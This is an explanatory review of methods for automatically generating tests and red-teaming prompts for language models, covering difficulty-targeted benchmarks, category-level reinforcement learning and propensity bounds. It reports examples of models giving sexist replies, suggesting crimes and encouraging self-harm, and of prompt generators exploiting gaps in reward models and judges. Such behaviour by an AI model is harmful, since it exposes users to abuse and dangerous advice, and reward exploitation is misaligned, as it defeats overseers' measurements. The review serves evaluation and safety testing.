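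Dsouza and colleagues set accuracy targets of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% for OpenAI's o4-mini. With GPT-5 as the designer, the average deviation on fresh problems was 5.3 percentage points for the spatial task, 9.0 for an arithmetic task and 13.2 for τ-bench's airline customer service. With a deviation of 13.2, a test meant to produce 50% accuracy might produce 37% or 63%. The margins of error are wide, about 13 points either way for the spatial task. The researchers describe these results as two to four times better than those of other methods, but the best alternative on each task had a deviation only 1.3 to 1.6 times as large.

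Feedback made a large difference. When GPT-5 chose settings once, without seeing any results, it missed the target by 24 to 45 points on average and did worse than random settings on two of the three tasks. This agrees with the earlier finding that the difficulty a tester requests is almost unrelated to how often models fail.

The search's small samples limit its accuracy. For airline tasks, the deviation was 5.3 points during the search, with 30 tasks per round, but 13.2 on fresh tasks. The arithmetic search used only ten problems per round, so measured accuracy moves in steps of 10 points and cannot exactly match a target of 25%. If the true accuracy is 50%, the measurement has a standard error of 16 points.

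A test can also meet its target for the wrong reason. To make the spatial task hard, the designers mostly chose larger boards and more moves, so a model that can handle rotation may still fail by miscounting. The arithmetic task can instead be easier than it looks. The target model must find operations that turn one number into another, but "subtract" always subtracts a number from itself, which gives 0, so a problem that seems to need ten steps can have a very short solution. A tester can look for both faults by reading a sample of the replies. Dsouza and colleagues leave realism and diversity to future work.

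### Choosing questions one at a time

AutoBencher and BeTaL score whole sets of questions, so a set that scores well can still contain many useless questions. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) scores each question separately. Its tests cover safety, false statements, privacy, and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

For every test except the privacy one, a generator writes candidates from outside sources, such as Wikipedia for facts and a database of AI incidents for harmful requests. Each candidate must be within the test's scope, have an answer or label that the source supports, and satisfy a quality judge. Three small models then attempt the candidates, and their results guide the next round. After the last round, a larger panel of models attempts every candidate, and a program builds the test by repeatedly adding the best-scoring question that isn't too similar to those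 already chosen.

The objectives share names with AutoBencher's but differ in meaning:

| Objective | AutoBencher | SSP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Best model's error rate on the set | Share of models that fail the question |
| Separability | Spread of the models' accuracies | p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass |
| Novelty | A ranking that earlier tests don't predict | Embedding distance from an existing test |
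| Diversity | Not included | Smallest embedding distance between chosen questions |

Separability has the highest weight, 5. It is 0.25 when half the models pass a question and 0 when all of them fail, which gives some protection against impossible questions. If difficulty had a weight of 1, a question that every model failed would score 1 on these two objectives, and one that half the models failed would score 0.5 + 5 × 0.25 = 1.75.

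Deniz and colleagues ranked 24 models, none of which had been used to choose the questions, so no question was selected because the ranked models happened to fail it. On safety, the gap between the best and worst models was 47.7 points, compared with 14.1 on an existing collection of tests. Rankings were similar across repeated runs, with stability scores from 0.87 to 0.98, where unrelated rankings would score about 0.5.

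Choosing questions for difficulty produced most of the benefit. The researchers used a measure that combines stability with the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than a point. On this measure, the full safety test scored 0.954, questions chosen for difficulty alone scored 0.947, and random questions scored 0.896. The measure doesn't account for variety, so the comparison can't show whether the diversity and novelty objectives made the test more varied.

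### Keeping the best prompt of each kind

A search for failures can return only one kind of prompt. Suppose an assistant invents references in 90% of replies about Bulgarian journals and 30% of replies about medicine. If the search keeps only the prompts that most often produce invented references, it discards the medical ones, even though far more users ask about medicine.

*Quality-diversity search* prevents this by making each prompt compete only with its own kind. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which *DéjàQ* (2026) uses to write training questions, not tests. Applied to test prompts, it works like this:

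1. The tester lists some attributes and their values, and every combination becomes a cell in a grid.
2. A program places some starting prompts in their cells.
3. It picks a prompt from the grid, and a language model alters it.
4. The program determines which cell the new prompt belongs to and scores it, for example by how often the target model fails.
5. The new prompt takes the cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

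A new medical prompt with a failure rate of 40% would replace the one at 30%, regardless of the failure rates of the Bulgarian prompts. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the aim as a collection whose members are individually strong and collectively diverse. If the program runs each prompt only once, a prompt that produced a failure by luck can stay in its cell for a long time, so the tester should rerun the prompts that are kept.

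The grid guarantees variety only in the attributes the tester chose. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) studied a grid of 90 tests for an airline's customer service agent, with 30 requirements and three kinds of scenario for each. The generator filled each cell once, without competition. Yadav then damaged the agent in seven ways to see whether the tests would detect the damage. One change deleted a rule about cancelling within 24 hours, and no cell covered that rule. Another made the agent transfer every customer to a human, a behaviour the grid's attributes didn't describe.

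Averaging over the grid can also hide a failure. When Yadav removed the agent's cancellation tool, all eight tests that relied on it and had previously passed failed. The average over the 90 tests fell by only 8 points, below the 10-point threshold for reporting a problem. On 50 hand-written tasks, the number of passes rose from 25 to 27 because unrelated changes outweighed the damage. Scoring each cell separately would reveal the fault. This was a small pilot that ran each test once, but in any large grid, a fault that affects a few cells can't move the average far.

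### Wrong answer keys that look like difficulty

Faulty questions can look like difficult ones, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. In the Second World War example, suppose that 30% of the answers in the key are wrong and that no model gives those wrong answers. The three accuracies fall from 90%, 80% and 70% to 63%, 56% and 49%. Difficulty rises from 0.10 to 0.37 and separability falls to 0.047. The total rises from 0.77 to 0.84, so the search would select the faulty test over the original. If a weak model gave the same wrong answers as the key, the ranking could change and novelty would rise.

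Human reviewers found errors in about 5% of AutoBencher's questions, a rate similar to that of human-made tests. But the error rate can be high among the hardest questions even when it is low overall. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, and every model fails the same 40 of those 50 but only the same 38 of the other 950. If a tester keeps only the questions that every model fails, 40 of the remaining 78 have wrong answer keys.

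Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. People had relabelled its 50,000 test images, so Guo could count the wrong labels that a filter let through. Overall, 11.1% of the images had wrong labels, compared with 61% of those that all 66 image classifiers got wrong. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of images, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. Only 11% of the images that every classifier got wrong were clearly hard, meaning that they showed a single, correctly labelled object.

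Physics tests have the same problem. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. In three tests built from public material, 148 of the 152 failures came from faulty questions or grading, and the other four were the model's mistakes. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. Such a grader can also create false separability between models by marking some down for how they write a formula.

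Among the questions that models fail, the share that are faulty varies a lot. In *MMGist* (2026), a review of tests that combine images and text, reviewers confirmed faults in 27.8% of the 695 questions that all 12 models failed.

Testers have several ways to catch wrong keys:

- *An independent answer.* The generator can take the answer from a document or compute it with code, as in AutoBencher. This reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them.
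- *Comparison with the rest of the test.* If weak models pass a question more often than strong ones do, its key may be wrong. SSP-Bench's separability measure can't detect this, because p(1 − p) ignores which models pass. The correlation between passing a question and doing well on the others can, unless every model fails the question.
- *Human review of the hardest questions.* A random sample would mostly contain easy questions, where errors are rarer. In ImageNet-A, whose images people checked after an automatic filter, Guo estimates that 10% of labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.
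- *A trial of the filter.* Guo recommends running it on data whose labels people have already corrected, and publishing the error rate among the items that it keeps.

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, recommend publishing the share of invalid questions alongside the difficulty. They had language models write about 16,700 questions, and the invalid share ranged from 3.5% to 14.1% across the six main generators. Generators with more invalid questions tended to write tests that were worse at distinguishing strong models from weak ones (correlation −0.62). This is weak evidence because it covers only six generators, but it fits the other results.

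Errors in a seed can also spread to the variants generated from it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from older tests repeated in newer ones, sometimes across many generated variants. Checking the seed's answer before generating variants takes much less work than checking every variant afterwards.

### Obscure subjects that look like novelty

Suppose the three models from the earlier example take a multiple-choice test on a subject none of them knows. They guess among four options for each question and score 26%, 22% and 28%. Difficulty is 0.72 and separability is only 0.022, but novelty is 0.5 because the models' order is due to luck and earlier tests don't predict it. The total is 1.44, nearly twice that of the sound test on the Second World War.

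AutoBencher's salience rule is meant to exclude such subjects, but it doesn't check individual questions. The Wikipedia article on the Permian extinction had 1.6 million views, yet one question in that test was about the ratio of carbon isotopes in buried organic matter. Crowdworkers rated AutoBencher's economics questions slightly more important on average than those in MMLU, a standard human-made test, but they rated 10% of AutoBencher's as having no importance, compared with 2% of MMLU's. Testers therefore need people to rate individual questions as well as subjects.

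Another check is to write new questions on the same subject and see whether the models score similarly. Li and colleagues did this with three sets of questions, and the correlations between the models' accuracies were 0.96 to 0.98, which guessing would not produce. This check shows that a gap in knowledge is real, but it doesn't show whether the gap matters to anyone.

Deniz and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of SSP-Bench's factual questions also depends mainly on how obscure the source facts are. When they replaced the three small models that guided the generator with much stronger ones, the average difficulty rose only from 0.261 to 0.262. Models also failed 31.7% of questions with numerical answers but fewer than 9% of those about years or historical periods. A low score on such a test may therefore mean that a model is bad at recalling exact figures. Publishing separate scores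 for each type of answer would show this.

SSP-Bench's measure of novelty has a different weakness. A generator could raise its novelty by drifting off the subject, because a prompt about something else can also be far from existing tests. The scope check is meant to prevent this. Two people also labelled 200 prompts each for safety and over-refusal, and both people's labels matched the automatic ones on 93.5% of the prompts for safety and 99% for over-refusal.

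## Training a prompt generator with reinforcement learning

A search like AutoBencher's starts from scratch for every new test, because the generator keeps nothing from the last one. A generator trained with reinforcement learning can write any number of high-scoring prompts without further search. But anything the reward doesn't measure may disappear from its prompts.

### One training step

Suppose a tester trains a generator to find requests that make an assistant invent references. One step might go like this:

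1. *Writing.* The generator writes four prompts from the same instruction.
2. *Answering.* The target model replies to each prompt ten times.
3. *Scoring.* A judge marks the replies that contain an invented reference. The shares are 60%, 20%, 0% and 0%, so the rewards are 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0.
4. *Comparing.* A program subtracts the average reward, 0.2, from each. The results, called advantages, are +0.4, 0, −0.2 and −0.2.
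5. *Updating.* The program adjusts the generator's parameters to make the first prompt more probable and the last two less probable.

In symbols, the program moves the parameters in the direction

Σ Aᵢ × ∇ log π(xᵢ)

where Aᵢ is the advantage of prompt xᵢ, π(xᵢ) is the probability that the generator writes it, and ∇ gives the change in the parameters that raises that probability fastest. The target model stays the same throughout.

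Raising the probability of one prompt also raises that of similar prompts, so the generator can learn to produce a kind of request, not just one sentence. But it learns only from differences in reward, so if all four prompts had received the same reward, every advantage would be 0 and the generator would have learned nothing from the 40 replies.

### The terms of the reward

A reward that counts only failures gives the generator no credit for anything else a tester wants. A fuller reward for a prompt *x* has four terms:

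reward(x) = effect(x) + a × realism(x) + b × novelty(x) − β × log[π(x) / π₀(x)]

π₀(x) is the probability of the prompt under the starting model, and *a*, *b* and β are weights. The last term, averaged over the generator's prompts, is the KL penalty.

- *Effect* is what the prompt does to the target model, such as the share of replies that fail. Without this term, the generator would find failures no faster than an untrained one.
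- *Realism* might come from a detector trained on real messages. Without it, a request for Bulgarian journals of the 1970s beats a student's ordinary question, because it makes the assistant fail more often.
- *Novelty* is how much the prompt differs from others in the batch or from earlier finds. Without it, a thousand rewordings of one successful prompt earn as much as a thousand separate discoveries.
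- *Closeness* to the starting model keeps the text readable. Without it, the generator can drift into strings that nobody would write but that happen to score well.

Keeping a generator close to its starting model doesn't make its prompts realistic unless that model already writes like a user. A generator that stays close to an ordinary chat model will keep writing the polite, complete messages that make simulated users easy to spot.

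The weight β also affects which failures the tester sees. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, an early project of the non-profit lab Transluce, aims for the distribution of prompts given that some behaviour has occurred. By Bayes' rule,

P(x | behaviour) ∝ P(x) × P(behaviour | x)

The KL-penalised reward can lead to the same distribution. As the account of repetition in chat models explained, the best policy under such a reward gives each text a probability proportional to π₀(x) × exp(reward / β). If the reward is log P(behaviour | x), this becomes

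π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × P(behaviour | x)^(1/β)

When β is 1 and the starting model writes each prompt as often as users do, this is Bayes' rule. The generator then writes each kind of prompt in proportion to how many failures that kind causes in real use.

Suppose users ask for medical references 1,000 times as often as for old Bulgarian ones, and the assistant invents references in 30% of the medical cases and 90% of the Bulgarian ones. With β = 1, the fully trained generator writes about 333 medical prompts for every Bulgarian one. With β = 0.1, the threefold difference in failure rate is raised to the power 10, which gives about 59,000, and the generator writes about 59 Bulgarian prompts for every medical one. Real training usually stops well before this optimum, but it shifts the generator in the same direction.

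The Transluce project first trained a reverse model, which takes a reply and generates a prompt that could have produced it. It then used reinforcement learning to make the model's prompts more likely to cause the chosen behaviour. Later rounds pushed the model towards prompts that earlier rounds had missed, which acts as a novelty term.

### The R-Zero reward

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward simple enough to work through by hand. R-Zero generates maths questions for training a model, not for testing one. One model, the challenger, writes the questions, and another, the solver, answers them. Both start as copies of the same model and take turns training.

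The solver answers each question ten times. R-Zero has no answer key, so it takes the most common answer as correct and calculates *p*, the share of answers that agree with it. Then

uncertainty = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

If 5 of the 10 answers agree, *p* is 0.5 and uncertainty is 1, its maximum. Uncertainty falls to 0.2 if 9 agree and to 0 if all 10 agree.

To discourage repetition, a program compares the wording of the questions in a batch using BLEU. It groups similar questions into clusters and subtracts each cluster's share of the batch:

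reward = max(0, uncertainty − λ × cluster size / batch size)

Huang and colleagues set λ to 1. If 5 of 10 answers to a question agree, and the question is in a cluster of 8 from a batch of 64, its reward is 1 − 8/64 = 0.875. A question in the wrong format gets 0. Training also includes a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01.

The repetition penalty is fairly mild. A question unlike any other in the batch, on which 6 of 10 answers agree, gets 0.8 − 1/64, or about 0.78, which is less than each of the eight similar questions gets. The penalty becomes severe only when a cluster makes up a large part of the batch. The penalty also depends on wording, so the four stories about 12 − 5 from the account of diversity measures would almost certainly count as four separate clusters.

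Even so, the penalty seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues removed it, a small solver's average fell from 49.07 to 45.76 on maths tests and from 31.15 to 28.73 on general reasoning tests. In a separate comparison, a solver trained on questions from an untrained challenger averaged 45.01 in maths. Removing the penalty therefore eliminated most of the maths gain from training the challenger. This is indirect evidence about variety, because it measures the solver's progress and not the questions.

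A reward designed for training data doesn't necessarily suit a test. A solver learns most from questions it sometimes gets right, but a tester may want the ones a model always gets wrong. *ANCORA* (2026), another system that generates training problems, includes rewards based on the solver's pass rate *p*. One is 4p(1 − p), and another pays only when exactly one attempt succeeds. For ten attempts, they compare with a simple reward for failure as follows:

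| Correct attempts out of 10 | Share of failures | 4p(1 − p) | Exactly one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward based on the share of failures is highest for questions nobody can answer, including those with a wrong answer key. The other two rewards are zero for such questions, but they are also zero for a sound question that the tested model can never answer correctly. Tests of conduct, such as whether a model insults the user, have no answer key, but the judge can still make mistakes.

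R-Zero's reward also fails to account for how the answers that differ from the most common one are distributed. If five of ten answers are 12 and the other five are 15, the question may be ambiguous. If the other five all differ from each other, the question is more likely to be just hard, but it gets the same uncertainty score of 1. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps this reward for the challenger, but before training the solver, it discards questions whose two most common answers have similar numbers of votes.

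The challenger's questions also vary by the kind of mistake they target, since questions with different wording can expose the same weakness. An outside helper model compares the solver's failed attempts with successful ones and records the causes of error. The challenger then targets the most common causes in some of its questions and explores freely in the rest. With an 8-billion-parameter solver, the system averaged 72.3% on five maths tests, compared with 67.8% for R-Zero. The gain reflects the whole system, including the new filter and the helper model.

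### Training on categories of request

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a test generator to find failures that ordinary users might encounter. They argue that optimising single prompts finds wording so specific that nobody is likely to send it, so they optimised *categories*, short lists of attributes such as "the query is in Chinese" and "the query asks about family roles". Many different messages can fit one category.

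The researchers began with 1.4 million real queries, about half from WildChat and a third from the LMSYS collection, using only the first message of each conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each query with ten attributes. They used these attributes to make four categories per query, containing one, two, three and four attributes. They then trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the pairs of categories and queries. The *category generator* learned to write categories as they occur in the data, and the *query generator* learned to write a message that fits a given category.

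The tests cover 12 principles taken from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, for example that an assistant should not be sexist or claim a life history. For each principle, a *reward model* scores how badly a reply breaks it. The researchers trained these models on GPT-4.1 Mini's choices between pairs of exchanges. If two exchanges differ in score by *d*, the reward model predicts that the judge would call the higher-scoring one worse with probability

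1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A score difference of 2 corresponds to 88%. Only differences are meaningful, so a score of 0 doesn't mark the line between acceptable and unacceptable replies, and scores for different principles are not comparable.

A second model, the *filter*, measures how openly a query asks for the bad behaviour. If a query is more explicit than a set threshold, the exchange gets the minimum score, however bad the reply is. A tester can move the threshold to search for anything from malicious requests to completely innocuous ones.

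The first of the two search methods, *category-level RL*, trains the category generator. Each step works as follows:

1. The category generator writes 16 categories, arranged in eight pairs.
2. The query generator writes a set of queries for each category, and the target model answers them.
3. The reward model scores every exchange. The highest score in a category becomes that category's reward.
4. In each pair, a program subtracts the other category's reward to get the advantage. If the rewards are 4 and 1, the advantages are +3 and −3.
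5. The program updates the category generator and leaves the query generator unchanged.

The researchers judged the final categories by their average score over 16 queries, but training on the highest score led to better averages, possibly because a single bad reply is easier to detect early in training than a small change in the average. They used no KL penalty because it made training unstable. The fixed query generator partly replaces this penalty by turning whatever the category generator writes into something like a user's message.

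The second method, *query-category iteration*, trains no model during the search:

1. A program keeps a pool of the five highest-scoring exchanges so far.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes what their queries have in common in five attributes, which form a new category.
3. The program makes 200 versions of this category, each keeping between one and five of its attributes at random, and adds 40 unrelated categories from the category generator.
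4. The query generator writes one query for each of the 240 categories, and the target model answers.
5. The five highest-scoring exchanges, old or new, form the next pool.

Dropping attributes helps show which ones cause the behaviour, because queries that lack an essential attribute get low scores and don't enter the pool. Each search tends to settle quickly on a subject that depends on its starting point, so the researchers ran 15 in parallel and kept the best category from any of them.

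### Results against random sampling

The researchers compared both methods with random sampling, which draws categories from the untrained category generator and keeps the best. Each method could send 102,400 queries to the target model. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the target, the best categories had these average scores over three runs:

| Principle | Random sampling | Category-level RL | Query-category iteration |
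|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Abuse | −1.06 | 7.75 | 3.26 |
| Religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both methods also beat random sampling in every other comparison, which covered all 12 principles with Llama 3.1 8B and these four with two more models. With Llama, reinforcement learning scored higher than query-category iteration on 11 of the 12 principles but needed more queries. A tester who can run only a few queries would do better with query-category iteration.

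The gaps are large. For religious discrimination, the scores for reinforcement learning and random sampling differ by 4.28, so the judge would pick a typical exchange from reinforcement learning as the worse of the two about 99% of the time. But the scores don't measure how often the target model breaks the principle.

The paper measures such rates for only two categories. In one, users asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in Russian for a set number of drawbacks of Paris, based on tourists' complaints, and 29.2% of its replies presented migrants as a problem. Changing any one attribute, such as the language or the city, lowered the rate, so the search had found a real but narrow combination of causes.

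The numerical comparison also leaves out the filter, so categories could score highly by openly asking for bad behaviour. In one run on the abuse principle, category-level RL produced a category with more than ten attributes that explicitly told GPT-4.1 Mini to be rude and aggressive. A model that insults a user on request has broken the principle, but the insult wouldn't surprise the user. The results therefore support the claim that both methods search efficiently for high scores, but they don't measure how much better the methods are at finding failures on innocent requests.

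The paper gives examples of innocent requests found with the filter on. Claude Sonnet 4 replied with sexist stereotypes when asked for funny names for women's courses, and Claude Opus 4.1 suggested serious crimes when asked for ideas for unofficial but legal car businesses. A developer would want to know about these failures, and a fixed test set might never have included either request.

Other examples are doubtful. When asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood and its mother's preparations. This counts as claiming a life history, but such essays are often written in the first person, and many readers would assume the narrator is fictional. Rahn and colleagues do not report checking the reward models against human judgement, so it is unclear how many high scores reflect this kind of misreading.

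### Whether the requests are natural

Rahn and colleagues write that their method keeps the queries realistic and diverse because the optimisation affects only the category generator. They infer this from the design, and report no discriminator test, no human ratings of realism and no count of how often the winning categories occur in real logs.

The inference is partly reasonable. The query generator learned from real messages and doesn't change during the search, so it can't learn to write strange strings that exploit errors in the reward model. Many of the published queries look like something a person might type.

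But the category generator can still produce strange combinations of attributes. The query generator was trained on categories with one to four attributes, while reinforcement learning sometimes produced categories with ten or more. Queries written to fit that many attributes may not resemble real messages. Queries also became more alike late in training, as the categories grew more specific.

Categories with many attributes also describe rare queries. If each attribute applied to one query in five and the attributes were independent, a category with ten attributes would match about one query in 10 million. Real attributes often occur together, so the true share could be much higher. Finding it would require counting the matching queries.

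Rahn and colleagues say random sampling is similar to simulating a deployment. However, it only loosely resembles OpenAI's deployment simulation, because it generates single messages in the style of older public data instead of replaying a product's recent conversations.

A tester could check naturalness with a discriminator test, then have a judge count how many messages in a fresh log fit the category. If one message in 100,000 fitted the Paris category and the 29.2% failure rate held for those messages, the failure would occur about three times per million messages. A developer could use this estimate to decide which failures to fix first.

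### Rewarding behaviour that almost never occurs

All these methods need some prompts to score better than others. Suppose a target model encourages self-harm in one reply in 10,000 to one prompt and one in a million to another. The first prompt is 100 times as likely to cause this failure, but if the tester samples 16 replies to each, both will almost certainly get a reward of 0, because even the first has only a 0.16% chance of producing a failure.

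*Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (Transluce, June 2025) addresses this problem. The method samples from a separate *proposal model* to get a smoother reward, as Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce explains in her talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. The reward, which Transluce calls the *propensity bound*, is a lower bound on how likely the behaviour is.

Bounds of this kind follow from a short argument. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the target model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*. The probability of the behaviour is the sum over all replies that show it:

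P(behaviour | x) = Σ p(y | x)

Now let a proposal model write only replies that show the behaviour, each with probability q(y). Multiplying and dividing by q(y) turns the sum into an average over the proposal model's replies:

P(behaviour | x) = Σ q(y) × [p(y | x) / q(y)] = average of p(y | x) / q(y)

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a rule known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

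log P(behaviour | x) ≥ average of [log p(y | x) − log q(y)]

The tester can estimate the right-hand side without waiting for the target model to misbehave. The proposal model writes a bad reply, and a program calculates the probability that the target model would write the same words. *RationalRewards* (2026) derives a bound in the same way for models that judge images, and *Priced Guidance* (2026) uses one to study how likely a language model is to reach a research idea without guidance.

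Suppose only two replies show the behaviour, and the target model writes them with probabilities of 0.00008 and 0.00002, or 0.0001 in total. If the proposal model writes each half the time, the average logarithm is

½ × log(0.00008 / 0.5) + ½ × log(0.00002 / 0.5) = log 0.00008

The bound is 0.00008, slightly below the true value. If the proposal model writes them 80% and 20% of the time, both ratios equal 0.0001 and the bound is exact. *Priced Guidance* proves, for its own setting, that a bound of this kind is exact only when the proposal matches the target model's distribution of successful outcomes. The log of the true value exceeds the log of the bound by the KL divergence between those distributions.

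If a new prompt makes both replies ten times as likely, the bound also rises tenfold. The generator can learn from this improvement even though 16 sampled replies to either prompt would usually contain no failure.

The propensity bound covers both how often replies meet a written criterion and how strongly they meet it, according to Transluce's summary on *3b1b Talent*, the recruitment page of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. Transluce used the bound to train generators against Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Testers need the probability of a particular reply, which companies often don't reveal for their own products. Testers can calculate it for these models because the developers have released the parameters.

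A high bound is evidence that a behaviour is at least that likely, as long as the judge recognises the behaviour correctly and the tester samples enough replies from the proposal model. The proposal model may write bad replies in a style that the target model would never use, so a low bound is not evidence of safety.

The bound also doesn't measure whether anyone would send the prompt. It concerns the probability of a behaviour once the target model has received *x*, and it holds equally well if *x* is nonsense. Transluce describes its prompts as realistic, but the realism has to come from another part of the reward or from the starting model. Rahn and colleagues object that failures found by optimising single prompts depend on the exact wording. A tester can check this by rewording the prompt several times and seeing whether the behaviour persists.

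A tester can directly estimate the rate of behaviours that are less rare. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six recent models with published parameters. The researchers found the prompts by automated search, without training a generator, and then sampled many new replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurred. Some appeared in 1% of replies and others in nearly all.

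Much of their work went into the judge, which follows a list of yes/no questions for each behaviour. People reviewed what the search had found, and a language model revised the questions until the judge's labels consistently matched the reviewers' labels. The revisions were necessary because the searches often exploited gaps in the definitions. For example, an early version of the judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful.

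## How trained prompt generators collapse or exploit their reward

Reinforcement learning makes a generator's highest-reward prompts more common and the rest rarer. Suppose a generator is rewarded when an assistant invents sources. 10% of its prompts ask for old Bulgarian references, and the assistant invents sources for 90% of these. The other 90% ask for medical references, and it invents sources for 30% of those. If every 100 updates multiply the ratio of Bulgarian to medical prompts by nine, the Bulgarian share rises to 50% after 100 updates, 90% after 200 and about 99% after 300. The medical prompts still succeed 30% of the time, but their reward is below the generator's average, so each update makes them rarer.

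Once a kind of prompt becomes rare, it seldom recovers. If it makes up one prompt in 1,000, a batch of 64 has only a 6% chance of containing one, so the generator rarely receives the reward that would make such prompts more common. In self-play, the reward for one kind of question falls as the solver learns to handle it, which can lead the challenger to try other kinds. A target model under test doesn't learn, so the same prompt can receive the same reward indefinitely.

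Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) saw this narrowing in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote questions for a chatbot from DeepMind, and a classifier scored the chatbot's replies for offensiveness. When the question writer was trained with reinforcement learning, its questions provoked offensive replies far more often than when it was only given instructions, but they also became alike. A large share of the questions from the most strongly optimised generator involved being "invisible". A weaker KL penalty led to more offensive replies and less varied questions.

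### Repetition that the penalty missed

Most later studies of collapse concern challengers that write training questions, not tests. R-Zero, the self-play maths system described earlier, penalises each question according to how many others in its batch have similar wording. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's questions grew more similar during training, both to others in the same round and to those from earlier rounds. The penalty fell steadily over the same period, which wrongly suggested that the questions were becoming more varied.

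The penalty misses two kinds of repetition. It compares a question only with others in the same batch, so a challenger that puts one question about rearranging the letters of MATHEMATICS into every batch is barely penalised, even after hundreds of batches. It also compares only wording, so it can miss differently worded questions that are solved the same way. The challenger's output included three phrasings of one problem about arranging the letters of MATHEMATICS so that no two vowels are adjacent. It also included several problems that asked for the smallest *n* such that *n*, *n* + 1 and *n* + 2 are divisible by three given numbers. Only the three numbers changed, and the same method solves them all.

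R-Diverse compares questions by their solutions instead of their wording. A coding model translates each question into a short Python function that would solve it. Its instructions forbid comments and meaningful names, so apples and bus passengers both become *x*. They also require the model to keep the question's numbers separate from the calculation. The four stories about 12 − 5 in the discussion of diversity measures would become almost the same function. A second model then converts each function into an embedding.

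R-Diverse also remembers past questions. A program stores the embedding of every earlier question on which 30% to 80% of the solver's answers agreed. For a new question, it finds the highest similarity to any stored question, *m*, and the average similarity to all of them, *a*. The extra penalty is

½ × max(0, *m* − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, *a* − 0.25)

The first term discourages near-copies, and the second discourages a return to a crowded area even if no single stored question is very close. A question with *m* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.35 loses 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. In this version, the reward for uncertainty is at most 0.5, so this penalty removes at least half of it. Stored questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, so that it doesn't lose old skills.

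Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and averaged its scores on seven maths tests:

| System | Rounds of self-play | Maths average |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 42.58 |
| R-Zero | 3 | 49.07 |
| R-Zero | 5 | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse | 3 | 50.68 |
| R-Diverse | 5 | 52.59 |

The paper's headline gain of 3.52 points comes from comparing R-Diverse after five rounds with R-Zero after three. The gap is only 1.61 points when both have run three rounds, but almost ten when both have run five, because by then R-Zero has lost nearly everything it gained. The results therefore support R-Diverse mainly as a way to prevent the later decline. The decline was milder on a model twice the size, where R-Zero fell from 54.69 to 53.1 and R-Diverse reached 56.46.

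R-Diverse's average rose in every round, but some of the smaller steps are probably noise. Between the third and fourth rounds, the score on the AIME 2025 competition jumped from 6.25 to 16.04. That jump added 1.4 points to the average, which rose by only 0.95, so scores on the other six tests fell slightly overall. The same caution applies to the experiments that remove one part of the system, where the final average was 2.97 points lower without the memory and 2.09 points lower without the comparison of solutions.

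Those scores measure the solver, so Li and colleagues also examined the questions directly. They showed GPT-4o each new question beside the three most similar stored ones and asked whether it was a duplicate. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% under R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% under R-Diverse. These shares are high partly because they told GPT-4o to count any question that used the same technique as a duplicate, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The store also grows with every round, which makes a close match more likely even if the challenger doesn't change. This growth could explain some of R-Zero's rise, but R-Diverse's share fell despite it, which makes that fall more convincing.

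### Fewer topics and more predictable words

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, found the same narrowing by counting topics. He grouped about 12,500 human-written maths problems into 128 clusters by their embeddings, then assigned each challenger's questions to the nearest cluster:

| Challenger | Clusters used | Effective number of clusters | Share in the ten largest |
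|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 89 | 31 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 13 | 79.5% |
| Mishra's system | 107 | 56 | 42.4% |

The effective numbers follow from the entropies Mishra reports. By this measure, training under R-Zero removed more than half of the model's initial variety. One cluster held 951 questions, more than a third of the total, and almost all of those 951 asked for the smallest *n* that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

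Mishra's remedy multiplies the reward for suitable difficulty by a bonus for neglected clusters:

reward = difficulty term × (1 + 5 × e^(−visits / average visits))

A question from a cluster that the challenger has never visited earns six times the difficulty term, while an equally difficult question from a cluster with an average number of visits earns 2.8 times that term. In a cluster with ten times the average number of visits, the bonus is practically zero. Visit counts fade slowly and carry over between rounds. A question earns nothing if fewer than 50% or more than 90% of the solver's answers agree, however unusual its subject.

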